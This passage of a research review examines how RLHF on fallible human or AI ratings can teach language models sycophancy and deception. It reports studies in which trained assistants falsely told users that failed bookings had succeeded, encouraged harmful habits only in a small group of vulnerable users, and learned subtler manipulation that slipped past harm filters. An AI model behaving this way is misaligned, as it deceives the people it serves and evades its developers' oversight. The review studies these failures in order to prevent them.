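In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) seriously criticise the reading experiments. They examined the code and found that the reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage, and that the policy saw only the opening of the passage during training. In roughly 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the opening did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model trained this way can hardly learn to give correct answers more often, though it can learn to make its answers more convincing.

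They then repeated the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and asked for the reasoning before the answer instead of after it. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their control run doesn't support this. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow for this question, because a model whose accuracy stayed at chance could argue more and more persuasively without meeting it.

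They also did not repeat the human study. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and nobody has measured whether raters find those mistakes harder to catch than the untrained model's.

Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long text in the time they have. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the passage from the reward model, but a weaker one for withholding it from the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the policy read the passage it was being asked about.

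The programming experiment looks more reliable. Most of its problem descriptions were complete, though about a third were cut off, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it. Its main weakness is that it had only ten raters, and the rise in their individual error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The criticism therefore mainly concerns how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead, and the reading figures for this are probably too high. It does not undermine the human measurements, which showed that real raters erred more on one set of wrong answers than on another and that training produced the difference.

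### Raters that cannot change

Developers can freeze AI raters, which lets them test whether the fixed-error reading is sufficient. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models against frozen AI judges that scored answers without reasoning first (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). Those judges' scores rose towards the maximum, while a stronger judge's scores eventually fell. The frozen judges did not change during training, so the growing error must have come from changes in the answers.

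Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, also simulated the users, using language models that chatted with an assistant and gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the assistant on the ratings of its latest replies. It started as Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations before the retraining.

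In the four kinds of conversation, users sought support for a harmful habit, asked for a booking that then failed, wondered whether to try something risky, or asked about politics in a way that revealed their views. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour in their ratings, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful plans, told users that failed bookings had gone through and agreed with extreme opinions.

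Few real people would rate a therapist-like assistant that way, so the researchers reran the support conversations with only 2% of users rating it that way. The background given for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group and gave appropriate advice to everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages, and it also occurred when the background didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

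This kind of failure is hard to detect from an average. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as it did before training.

Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before each round of training. They tested versions that used a generic instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and one that reused the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to talk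 users out of booking at all, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the support and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Adding ordinary safety data helped even less. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it made little difference to the harmful replies in the support conversations. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

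Most of this again fits the fixed-error reading. The simulated users had fixed weights and instructions, so a given reply in a given conversation earned the same rating, on average, throughout training. The conversations about risky choices are a partial exception, because the assistant's reply could persuade the user to go ahead. The user then had a good experience, which raised the ratings of later replies, so the assistant benefited from a change in its rater. But the researchers built that link into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The result is evidence that training can teach an assistant to exploit such a link where one exists, but not about whether people have one.

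Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because the language model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. It can also learn to target individual raters if they hold the conversations themselves, since their messages reveal information about them.

### Ratings from real users

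Meta ran a live test on users of its chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to past hearts and added it, at a low or a higher weight, to rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
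|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts is a rise from about 0.1% of replies to 0.128%. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons, so it is also an observed reward rather than the true reward. Hearts and the helpfulness score still moved in opposite directions.

The goodbyes come from an error that was in the ratings from the start. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received one. Training on these ratings made the model say goodbye more often, and the most strongly trained version sometimes did so over and over to users who hadn't finished.

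Another of Han and colleagues' results is weak evidence that users' tastes held steady. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the real heart rate. If each new version had changed what its users liked, a model of past hearts should have predicted less well. But each test compared groups of users over the same period, so a slow drift in everyone's taste would have cancelled out.

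The best-known case in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well on the company's standard tests and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users and released the update.

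OpenAI finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

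The trial couldn't easily have revealed the problem, because it measured users' immediate approval, which is roughly what the new reward had trained the model to produce. Whatever made users overrate agreeable replies during training would have made them overrate the same replies in the trial. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' reactions.

We can't tell from OpenAI's account whether users' judgment changed. OpenAI published no ratings of the same replies from before and after the update, and four days is a short time for standards to shift. The preference users already had for agreeable replies is enough to explain what happened.

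### Arguments that move a verdict

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, kept the answer fixed and varied the arguments shown with it. They took 100 common-sense questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against every answer. People read one or both arguments, then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Each case received five ratings, for a total of 3,000. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study.

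| Argument shown | Social questions, correct answer | Social questions, wrong answer | General questions, correct answer | General questions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that the ratings of correct answers fell because arguing for something obvious makes it look doubtful. The arguments narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers from 1.8 to 1.0 points on social questions and from 1.9 to 1.1 on general ones.

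Showing raters both sides didn't restore their judgment. The gap was still only 1.0 and 1.5 points, so raters who hear a case for and a case against can end up less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than raters who hear neither. This is more worrying because the questions needed no expertise.

The experiment involved no training, and GPT-4o wrote its arguments on instruction. It shows that raters score the same answer differently depending on the words that accompany it. The fixed-error reading requires this kind of error, which training could reinforce. The researchers didn't test whether the raters judged later answers differently.

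The nearest thing to evidence for the changed-rater reading comes from research on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. In 91% of those trials, they raised no objection and wrote a justification for the rejected answer, often praising it. Wu also cites older experiments in which such swaps had lasting effects. People's later choices between faces followed the false feedback, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

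Those older findings show the kind of carry-over that the changed-rater reading needs. If people can adopt a preference because a web page attributed it to them, a fluent language model could plausibly have a similar effect. But in Wu's experiment the interface made the swap, no language model tried to persuade anyone, and the analysis didn't include the raters' later choices.

AI raters can change their verdicts too, at least within a conversation. Wu asked thirteen language models to pick the better of two answers and then pressed them to reconsider. The median model gave up its choice 91% of the time. In most training pipelines these changes can't accumulate, because the AI rater starts every comparison with a blank context. They could matter if the rater remembers earlier conversations or if the trained model can argue with it.

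### Telling the two readings apart

The existing data support the fixed-error reading, but partly because researchers have hardly looked for the other. An experiment that could find it would collect wrong answers from the starting model and from the trained one, and have both sets judged by fresh raters and by raters who have already spent time with the trained model. The invented figures below give the share of wrong answers that raters would approve:

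| Source of the rise | Fresh raters, old answers | Fresh raters, new answers | Exposed raters, old answers | Exposed raters, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed errors | 40% | 65% | 40% | 65% |
| Changed raters | 40% | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Some of each | 40% | 55% | 50% | 65% |

A developer who keeps the same raters through several rounds of training sees only fresh raters judging old answers and, later, exposed raters judging new ones. The rise is from 40% to 65% in every row, so no amount of routine labelling data can separate the explanations.

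A study also has to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of rating experience. People who have rated hundreds of answers may be tired or practised, whichever model wrote them. The comparison group should therefore rate the same number of answers from the starting model, on the same topics, and the study should assign raters to groups at random.

The test should also cover both facts that the trained model misstated and unrelated topics. If exposed raters err only on the misstated facts, they have picked up particular false beliefs, such as that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. If they also err on unrelated topics, they have become more trusting or less strict, which would be harder to correct. Repeating the test a week later would show whether either effect lasts.

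Such an experiment would need around 1,550 judgments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, if raters approve about 45% of wrong answers. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

Developers could run a cheaper version of the experiment by mixing the same few hundred old answers into every round of labelling. If long-serving raters approve more of the wrong answers than new recruits do, the raters have probably changed. But raters who stay may differ from those who leave, so a gap would be a reason to run the full experiment, not a substitute for it.

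## Do tired or unsure raters produce harmless noise?

Fatigue is the source of rater error that best fits the random-noise model. A rater who stops reading and clicks at random favours neither answer, so extra labels or a noise-corrected loss can make up for the errors. But a tired rater might fall back on a rule, such as picking the longer answer. Those errors would all favour the same kind of answer, so collecting more labels wouldn't cancel them out.

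### What happens over a long labelling job

The closest look at raters over time comes from a different task, labelling the sentiment of tweets. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana labelled 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. Nearly all the tweets ended up as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, with a clear rise for two of the three raters.

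Someone who chose evenly at random among three labels would produce runs averaging 1.5 labels, so a rise towards 1.9 suggests that raters were repeating a default label rather than clicking at random. A batch with more tweets of one kind would also lengthen the runs, but probably for all three raters, since they labelled the same tweets.

The fall in agreement is harder to interpret. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three raters labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets where their labels were more than a day apart. In later batches the raters spread their work over more days, probably because of university deadlines, so fatigue and scheduling changed together. Raters who worked at the same time might also have talked to each other, which could explain the 0.98. The raters sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but agreement fell most after their pace had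 levelled off, so their speed did not indicate when agreement would fall.

There is little direct evidence on how tiredness affects people who compare answers for hours. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when raters simply chose between two answers, and by 0.03 an hour when they used sliders that let them express doubt. Each group had only five raters and Du doesn't define the quality measure, so these figures establish very little. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), three of the seven people asked about comparing pairs of stories said they got tired, but only one of the three was sure that it would have changed their labels.

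Researchers in economics and health have more experience with this question because they run choice experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between described options. Two papers from these fields cite findings that fit the noise model. *Discrete choice experiments*, a 2025 primer, cites some evidence that choices become more erratic as the number of comparisons approaches 20, which doesn't imply biased estimates. *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a 2017 study of beef labelling, cites an analysis of five datasets that found no fatigue effect.

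A 2026 study of nurses' shift preferences, *Balancing the rota*, fits the idea of random noise less well. Over 12 choices, the nurses grew more averse to losing whole weekends, while their views on pay and night work held fairly steady. Random clicking would have weakened all three preferences. The change might be learning rather than fatigue, and the study can't separate the two. Choice experiments are also far shorter than a day of paid labelling, so they can't rule out effects that take hours to appear.

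### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters change their minds more often when they are less sure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one answer much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

This amount of instability isn't necessarily corruption. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks a given answer 80% of the time will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Changes of mind do harm when most of them go in the same direction, which a consistency score doesn't measure.

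Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, provide a good example. They analysed data in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, including pairs that made the same request in different words. For two prompts about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average moved by only 1 point because the swings cancelled out. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters were that inconsistent, and the average dropped by 15 points. A consistency check would treat the two pairs almost alike. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompt that mentioned ignoring alarms may honestly sound worse.)

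Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. Raters with above-median inconsistency were more permissive, scoring prompts 13.2 points lower on average. If that is right, inconsistent raters shift harm ratings downward as well as adding scatter, and a safety dataset that includes them will understate harm.

There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The measure of inconsistency compares the spread of a rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with the spread across prompts chosen at random from all those the person rated. It doesn't use repeated ratings, so a rater who draws sharp distinctions between privacy prompts counts as inconsistent. Guessing can also look like permissiveness, because random scores average 50, which is lenient for a prompt that careful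 raters score at 80. If the inconsistent raters were guessing, they should also have been harsher than the others on harmless prompts. An appendix reports that 17 prompts changed verdict when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that simple inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They also found that age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters when hiring.

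### Choices that raters don't recognise

In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, 50 people each made 20 comparisons. In four of those comparisons, the page where they explained their choice showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. The participants did not object to 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four, which seems to show that raters barely have preferences.

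In 35% of the swapped trials, the person's written explanation described the answer they had really chosen, so they remembered something about it even though they didn't object. In 21% it described the substitute, and in 36% it was too vague to match to either. The page showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to spot than it would be on a platform that displays both.

The experiment shows that asking raters to justify their labels afterwards is a poor way to check them, since many people will justify a choice they never made. The 91% is not an error rate for ordinary labelling systems, which store the first click, and nothing in the experiment suggests that those clicks were wrong that often.

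AI raters don't get tired, but they have a similar weakness. When Wu calmly and falsely told fifteen language models that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always corrected the claim. For some models, this depended on whether their earlier reasoning was visible. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it had written out its reasons, and 52% of the time when it had given only a label.

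### Random flips and targeted flips

Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels do by reversing a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and fitting reward models to the result. The reward margin is how much higher, on average, a model scores the answer that the original raters preferred. It halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). The theory of random flips predicts rates between these two, with a true gap of 2 points halving at about 20% and a very small gap at 25%.

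Accuracy on test pairs fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. Harmless noise should have this effect, since it shrinks the gaps but mostly preserves the order. A developer who monitors only accuracy won't notice the shrinkage. Lowering the KL penalty can partly offset it.

However, random errors in the labels can still bias a reward model. The noisier reward models relied more on length, with the correlation between an answer's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% random flips. Random flips don't favour long answers, so this probably happened because length is easier to learn from noisy labels than subtler qualities. With half the labels flipped, the labels contained no information, yet the reward model still tended to rank longer answers higher. As N grew, best-of-N selection with that model picked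 answers it scored higher, but the reward model trained on the original labels scored them no better than answers picked at random.

Wu then kept the share of reversed labels at 30% but chose which ones to reverse. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, and DeBERTa disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the signal largely intact, with 23% disagreement. Since unsure raters make most of their errors on close calls, this seems to count against the noise model.

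The result is surprising because the Bradley–Terry loss reacts most strongly to labels that contradict a large lead. The paper doesn't explain how Wu computed the margins used to sort the pairs, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The test also reversed every label in the chosen group, while an unsure rater gets about half of the close calls right. Such guessing makes close calls look like ties, but reversing every label teaches the reward model the opposite of a real preference, which is closer to a misjudgment that all the raters share.

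### Raters who drift together

Raters' judgments can shift in the same direction over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on 18 language models that had not changed. The share of comparisons in which voters called both answers bad rose significantly for 17 of them, by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend in comparisons between other models cut the average rise to 0.19 points, so most of the change was platform-wide. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), ratings of an unchanged research idea rose by 0.44 points between two rounds, more than the apparent improvement of 0.29 points in the AI-generated ideas.

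Drift of this kind does little harm to preference labels, because a rater who has become stricter marks down both answers and can still prefer the same one. A shared change in what raters value would do much more harm.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that working conditions could cause such a change. Raters often work for the same few vendors, on similar schedules, and some of them read distressing material. The paper hypothesizes that sustained strain makes people prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strained raters produce 20% of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting one of two otherwise equal answers, the overall split moves from 50/50 to 53/47. This gives the comforting answer a score lead of 0.12. At a β of 0.1, a policy that initially wrote both answers equally often would end up writing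 the comforting one 3.3 times as often as the other.

Checks on agreement between raters would miss this bias. Two raters who each split 50/50 agree 50% of the time, and two who each split 53/47 agree 50.2% of the time, so the bias makes the data look very slightly more reliable.

The paper also calculates that 1,000 raters could provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones if they work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The correlation makes any estimate less precise, but it doesn't create the bias. A shared shift of 3 points would remain after averaging even if the raters were otherwise independent.

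These numbers are all illustrative. The paper states that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators. The paper's most direct prediction is that raters favor validating answers more as they see more distressing material. Only companies with records on individual raters could test this.

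### How a shortcut turns fatigue into a bias

Suppose a rater is too tired to read the answers in 20% of comparisons. If they guess at random in those, two equally good answers still each win half the time. If they pick the longer answer instead, it wins 60% of the time (half of the 80% they read, plus all of the 20% they don't). That gives the longer answer a score lead of 0.405, the same as the agreement bias in the running example. At an optimisation strength of 5, the trained policy would write the longer of two equally good answers 7.6 times as often as the shorter.

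A measured error rate doesn't distinguish the two raters. If the longer answer is better half the time, both are wrong on half of the comparisons they don't read.

A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer produces random labels, as long as the interface assigns the sides at random. But if the newest model's answer always appears on the left, the same habit favours that model. Shuffling the sides doesn't remove a bias toward longer or more fluent answers, because length and fluency belong to the answer itself.

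Some evidence suggests that raters use such shortcuts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) estimates that length is associated with about 66% of raters' advantage over chance when they compare answers, though longer answers may also have been better. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, evaluators were more satisfied with longer answers that had more references, even when their credibility was questionable. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for comparing models, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers, but it doesn't measure how many do. These papers don't show whether people rely on these cues more as they tire.

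### Checking and paying raters

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares two ways of finding inattentive raters. One is to have an expert check a sample of each rater's labels. On three of the four datasets examined, the expert has to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, because so many comparisons are close calls on which two careful people may disagree. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that is roughly a tenth to a half of the week's work.

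The other way is to show raters some comparisons twice. An attentive rater with stable preferences will nearly always repeat their choice, while a rater who guesses will do so half the time. The company can then tie pay to the result. As the number of checks grows, pay that rises in proportion to measured consistency approaches the ideal contract faster than a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

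This scheme assumes that inattentive raters guess at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent and would earn the full bonus, so paying for consistency could encourage that shortcut.

Fatigue is therefore noise only when the rater's fallback has nothing to do with what the answers say:

| What the tired or unsure rater does | What the reward model learns | Do repeated comparisons reveal it? |
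|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Smaller score gaps | Yes |
| Picks the left-hand answer, with sides assigned at random | Smaller score gaps | Only if the repeat swaps the sides |
| Picks the longer or more fluent answer | A preference for length or fluency | No |
| Comes to prefer comforting answers, as colleagues do | A preference for comfort | Only if the change happens between the two ratings |

Changes of mind on close calls mostly belong in the first row. We don't know how much of the effect of fatigue belongs in the third row, but a developer who keeps timestamps could find out. They could fit raters' choices to features such as accuracy and length, separately for the first and last hours of the raters' sessions. If tired raters guess, all the weights should shrink by about the same factor. If the weight on accuracy shrinks while the weight on length holds steady or grows, the raters are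 using length as a shortcut.

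## Which guarantees survive realistic corruption

In the running example, 105 of 1,000 labels favour the worse answer, and 60 of those errors fall in the 100 pairs that compare a flattering wrong answer with a correct one. The example is small enough that readers can work through each correction method by hand.

For simplicity, assume all 100 mixed pairs share one score gap and the other 900 pairs share another. The starting model agrees with 30% of false beliefs, and the developer trains it at an optimisation strength of 5. Without correction, agreement with false beliefs rises to 76%.

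### One dataset, seven treatments

A developer who checks a sample of labels finds 10.5% of them wrong and takes that as the flip rate. In the mixed pairs, the correction turns the observed 60% preference for the wrong answer into

(0.60 − 0.105) / (1 − 2 × 0.105) = 0.63

The method assumes that random flips hid part of the raters' preference for flattery, so it adds that part back. Agreement after training rises to 85%. In the other 900 pairs, where the better answer wins 95% of the time, the same formula gives 107%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the robust loss keeps falling as the gap between scores grows, unless the scores are limited. A flip rate of 5% would suit those 900 pairs, but it still gives 61% in the mixed pairs. Correcting for any flip rate between zero and one half moves a majority further from an even split.

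Label smoothing, a mistake under the random-noise theory, does less harm here. It lowers the apparent preference to 58% and agreement to 68%, but only because it shrinks every gap, including the correct ones, as weaker optimisation would.

Under majority voting, hiring more raters increases the bias if each of them independently picks the flattering answer 60% of the time. A majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 68% of the time.

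Trimming fails for a different reason, which is that the true fit can require dropping more labels than a false one. Suppose the developer lets the trimmed likelihood method of Mandal and colleagues drop up to 105 labels. The true fit, in which the correct answer is better in every pair, has to drop all 105 wrong labels for the rest to agree with it. A fit that prefers flattery in the mixed pairs has to drop only 85 labels, which are the 40 honest labels in those pairs and the 45 random errors.

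The alternating algorithm moves toward the wrong fit from the first step because it discards the labels its current scores make least probable. After the first fit, the 45 random errors have a probability of about 5% each, the 40 honest labels about 40%, and the 60 flattering ones about 60%. The algorithm drops all 45 errors, all 40 honest labels, and 20 of the flattering ones. The next fit includes 40 mixed pairs, and the flattering answer wins in all of them.

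| Method | Apparent preference for the wrong answer in mixed pairs | Agreement with false beliefs after training |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 76% |
| Label smoothing at 10.5% | 58% | 68% |
| Flip-rate correction at 10.5% | 63% | 85% |
| Majority vote of three raters | 65% | 90% |
| Trimming 50 labels | 63% | 86% |
| Trimming 105 labels | 100% | Close to 100% |
| Agreement penalty with perfect detection | 60%, which the penalty cancels | 30% |

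Only the agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues stops the increase in agreement, and it works only for false beliefs and endorsements that the developer can detect. If the developer detects 80% of the false beliefs and the penalty works perfectly on those, agreement still rises to 39% on average.

Shapira and colleagues consider sycophancy fairly easy to reduce once a reliable detector exists. They leave open whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would. The penalty can succeed where the other methods fail because it uses a list of false beliefs, and the ratings don't contain that information.

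### A bound on the average can miss a tenth of the prompts

None of this contradicts the worst-case theorems. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a policy loses at most 10.5% of the available reward, averaged over all prompts. A policy that answers perfectly on 90% of prompts and endorses the user's false belief on the other 10% meets that guarantee. A bound of this kind allows the policy to fail on every prompt in a group that is smaller than the corrupted share.

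The theorem doesn't apply to the example. With a corrupted share of 10.5%, the theorem's uniform coverage condition requires an average squared difference of at least 0.525 in every feature. Agreement differs in only a tenth of the pairs, so its average squared difference is at most 0.4.

The guarantees of Bukharin and colleagues and of Ni and Lai don't help either, because a stable bias keeps corrupting about 60 of every 1,000 labels.

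### Ten raters and a tied vote

The mirror-world proof of Everitt and colleagues shows that no method can succeed using the ratings alone if they can be corrupted in any way. The same result follows from an assumption that allows only much milder corruption.

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and only four of them are honest on this kind of question. Raters 1 to 5 vote for A, and raters 6 to 10 vote for B. If A is right, the honest raters could be 1 to 4, with rater 5 corrupted but voting correctly by chance. If B is right, the honest raters could be 6 to 9, with rater 10 corrupted but voting correctly by chance. Each rater votes the same way in both cases, so a method that uses only ratings must treat the two cases the same.

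If a learner picks answer A with probability q, and the right answer is worth Δ more than the wrong one, its average loss is (1 − q)Δ when A is right and qΔ when B is right. These losses add up to Δ, so at least one is Δ/2 or more. Further questions of the same kind don't help, because the votes can split the same way every time.

If six of the ten raters are honest, the argument fails, because the right answer always gets at least six votes. The limit of one half is the usual breakdown point, but here it applies separately to each kind of question. Even if all ten raters judged arithmetic perfectly, that record would not show which five to believe when they split five to five over a misconception the user is attached to.

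Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, call this pattern contextual sycophancy and state a general theorem about it. If fewer than half of the raters are honest on a share μ of prompts, there are two possible truths that produce identical ratings but have different best answers. Any method without outside information loses at least Δμ/4 per prompt on average under one of them. If Δ is 0.8 and μ is 0.1, this minimum loss is only 0.02 per prompt averaged over all prompts, but 0.2 per disputed prompt.

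The theorem appears to be true, but the written proof doesn't establish it. In the proof, the corrupted raters score A low and B high whatever the truth is. With four honest raters and six corrupted ones, A gets four votes and B gets six if A is right, while all ten raters choose B if B is right. A rule that follows a unanimous vote and otherwise sides with the minority gets both cases right. The proof argues that the ratings stay the same when the truth and the corrupted reports are both reversed, but it can't reverse the corrupted reports because it has already fixed them.

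The 5-to-5 arrangement repairs the argument by having just enough corrupted raters vote correctly to split the votes evenly, so the ratings are identical in both cases. This works for any honest share below one half, even with random noise in everyone's scores. It also improves the constant from one quarter to one half, because the proof as written halves the loss once more than necessary.

Real raters' mistakes are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern, but the running example has a milder version of the same problem. If raters choose a flattering answer over a better correction 60% of the time, they produce the same labels as unbiased raters who judge the flattering answer to be 0.405 points better.

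A stronger learner doesn't avoid this problem either. Ghasemi and Crowley's earlier paper, *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), considers cases where the answer that raters favour is worth Δ less than the truly best one. In these cases, any learner whose average shortfall in observed reward goes to zero must lose about Δ per round in true reward, and learning the ratings faster only makes it settle on the wrong answer sooner.

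### Can a developer find the bias without knowing the truth?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when an observer can tell from a person's choices that the person is biased. In the model, the person repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates, and learns from the results they perceive. Under a static bias, the person misperceives results at fixed rates. For example, someone who recognises every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes will think that an option with a 20% success rate works 60% of the time (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8).

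This person behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom the option does work 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on the choices can tell the two apart better than chance, no matter how many choices are recorded.

An observer who can intervene sometimes does better. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, but a person with strong confirmation bias, who discounts failures more the surer they already are, keeps choosing it. If the person starts out confident enough, the observer can tell the two cases apart as reliably as they like by making the run of failures long enough. The test can fail for a static bias, because someone who only overlooks successes perceives a forced failure just as an unbiased person does. It is not yet known whether watching alone can reveal confirmation bias.

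Preference data allow a different intervention, which is to keep the two answers and reverse the belief in the prompt. Let g be the wrong answer's lead when agreement plays no part, and b the bonus that raters give for agreement. Suppose the wrong answer wins 60% of the time when the user thinks that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and 20% when the user thinks it isn't. Then

g + b = 0.405 and g − b = −1.39

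which gives b = 0.90 and g = −0.49. Without the bonus, the wrong answer would win only 38% of the time.

This method measures the agreement bias without anyone checking the facts. It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the user's belief doesn't change which answer is better. That assumption is reasonable for facts but less so for advice. The method can't reveal a misconception that the raters share, because that misconception contributes to g whichever belief the prompt states. The developer needs someone who knows the truth to find those errors.

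### What audits buy

An audit is a check of true quality that the developer trusts more than ordinary ratings. One perfectly reliable audit settles the 5-to-5 vote. If auditors are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote among three auditors is right 97% of the time, and a majority vote among five is right 99% of the time.

Ghasemi and Crowley designed an algorithm that uses occasional audits to learn which raters to trust on which kinds of question. Each round has five steps:

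1. For each rater, a small logistic model predicts from the features of the question how likely the rater is to be reliable on it.
2. The learner picks the answer with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that it tries answers it knows little about.
3. All the raters score that answer.
4. With a small probability p, an auditor determines whether the answer was good. Each rater's trust model then moves up if the rater's score matched the audit and down if it didn't.
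5. The learner updates its reward estimates, weighting each score by the predicted trust in that rater.

Over T rounds, the total loss of true reward is at most of the order

√(T × V / p) + d√T + tolerance × T

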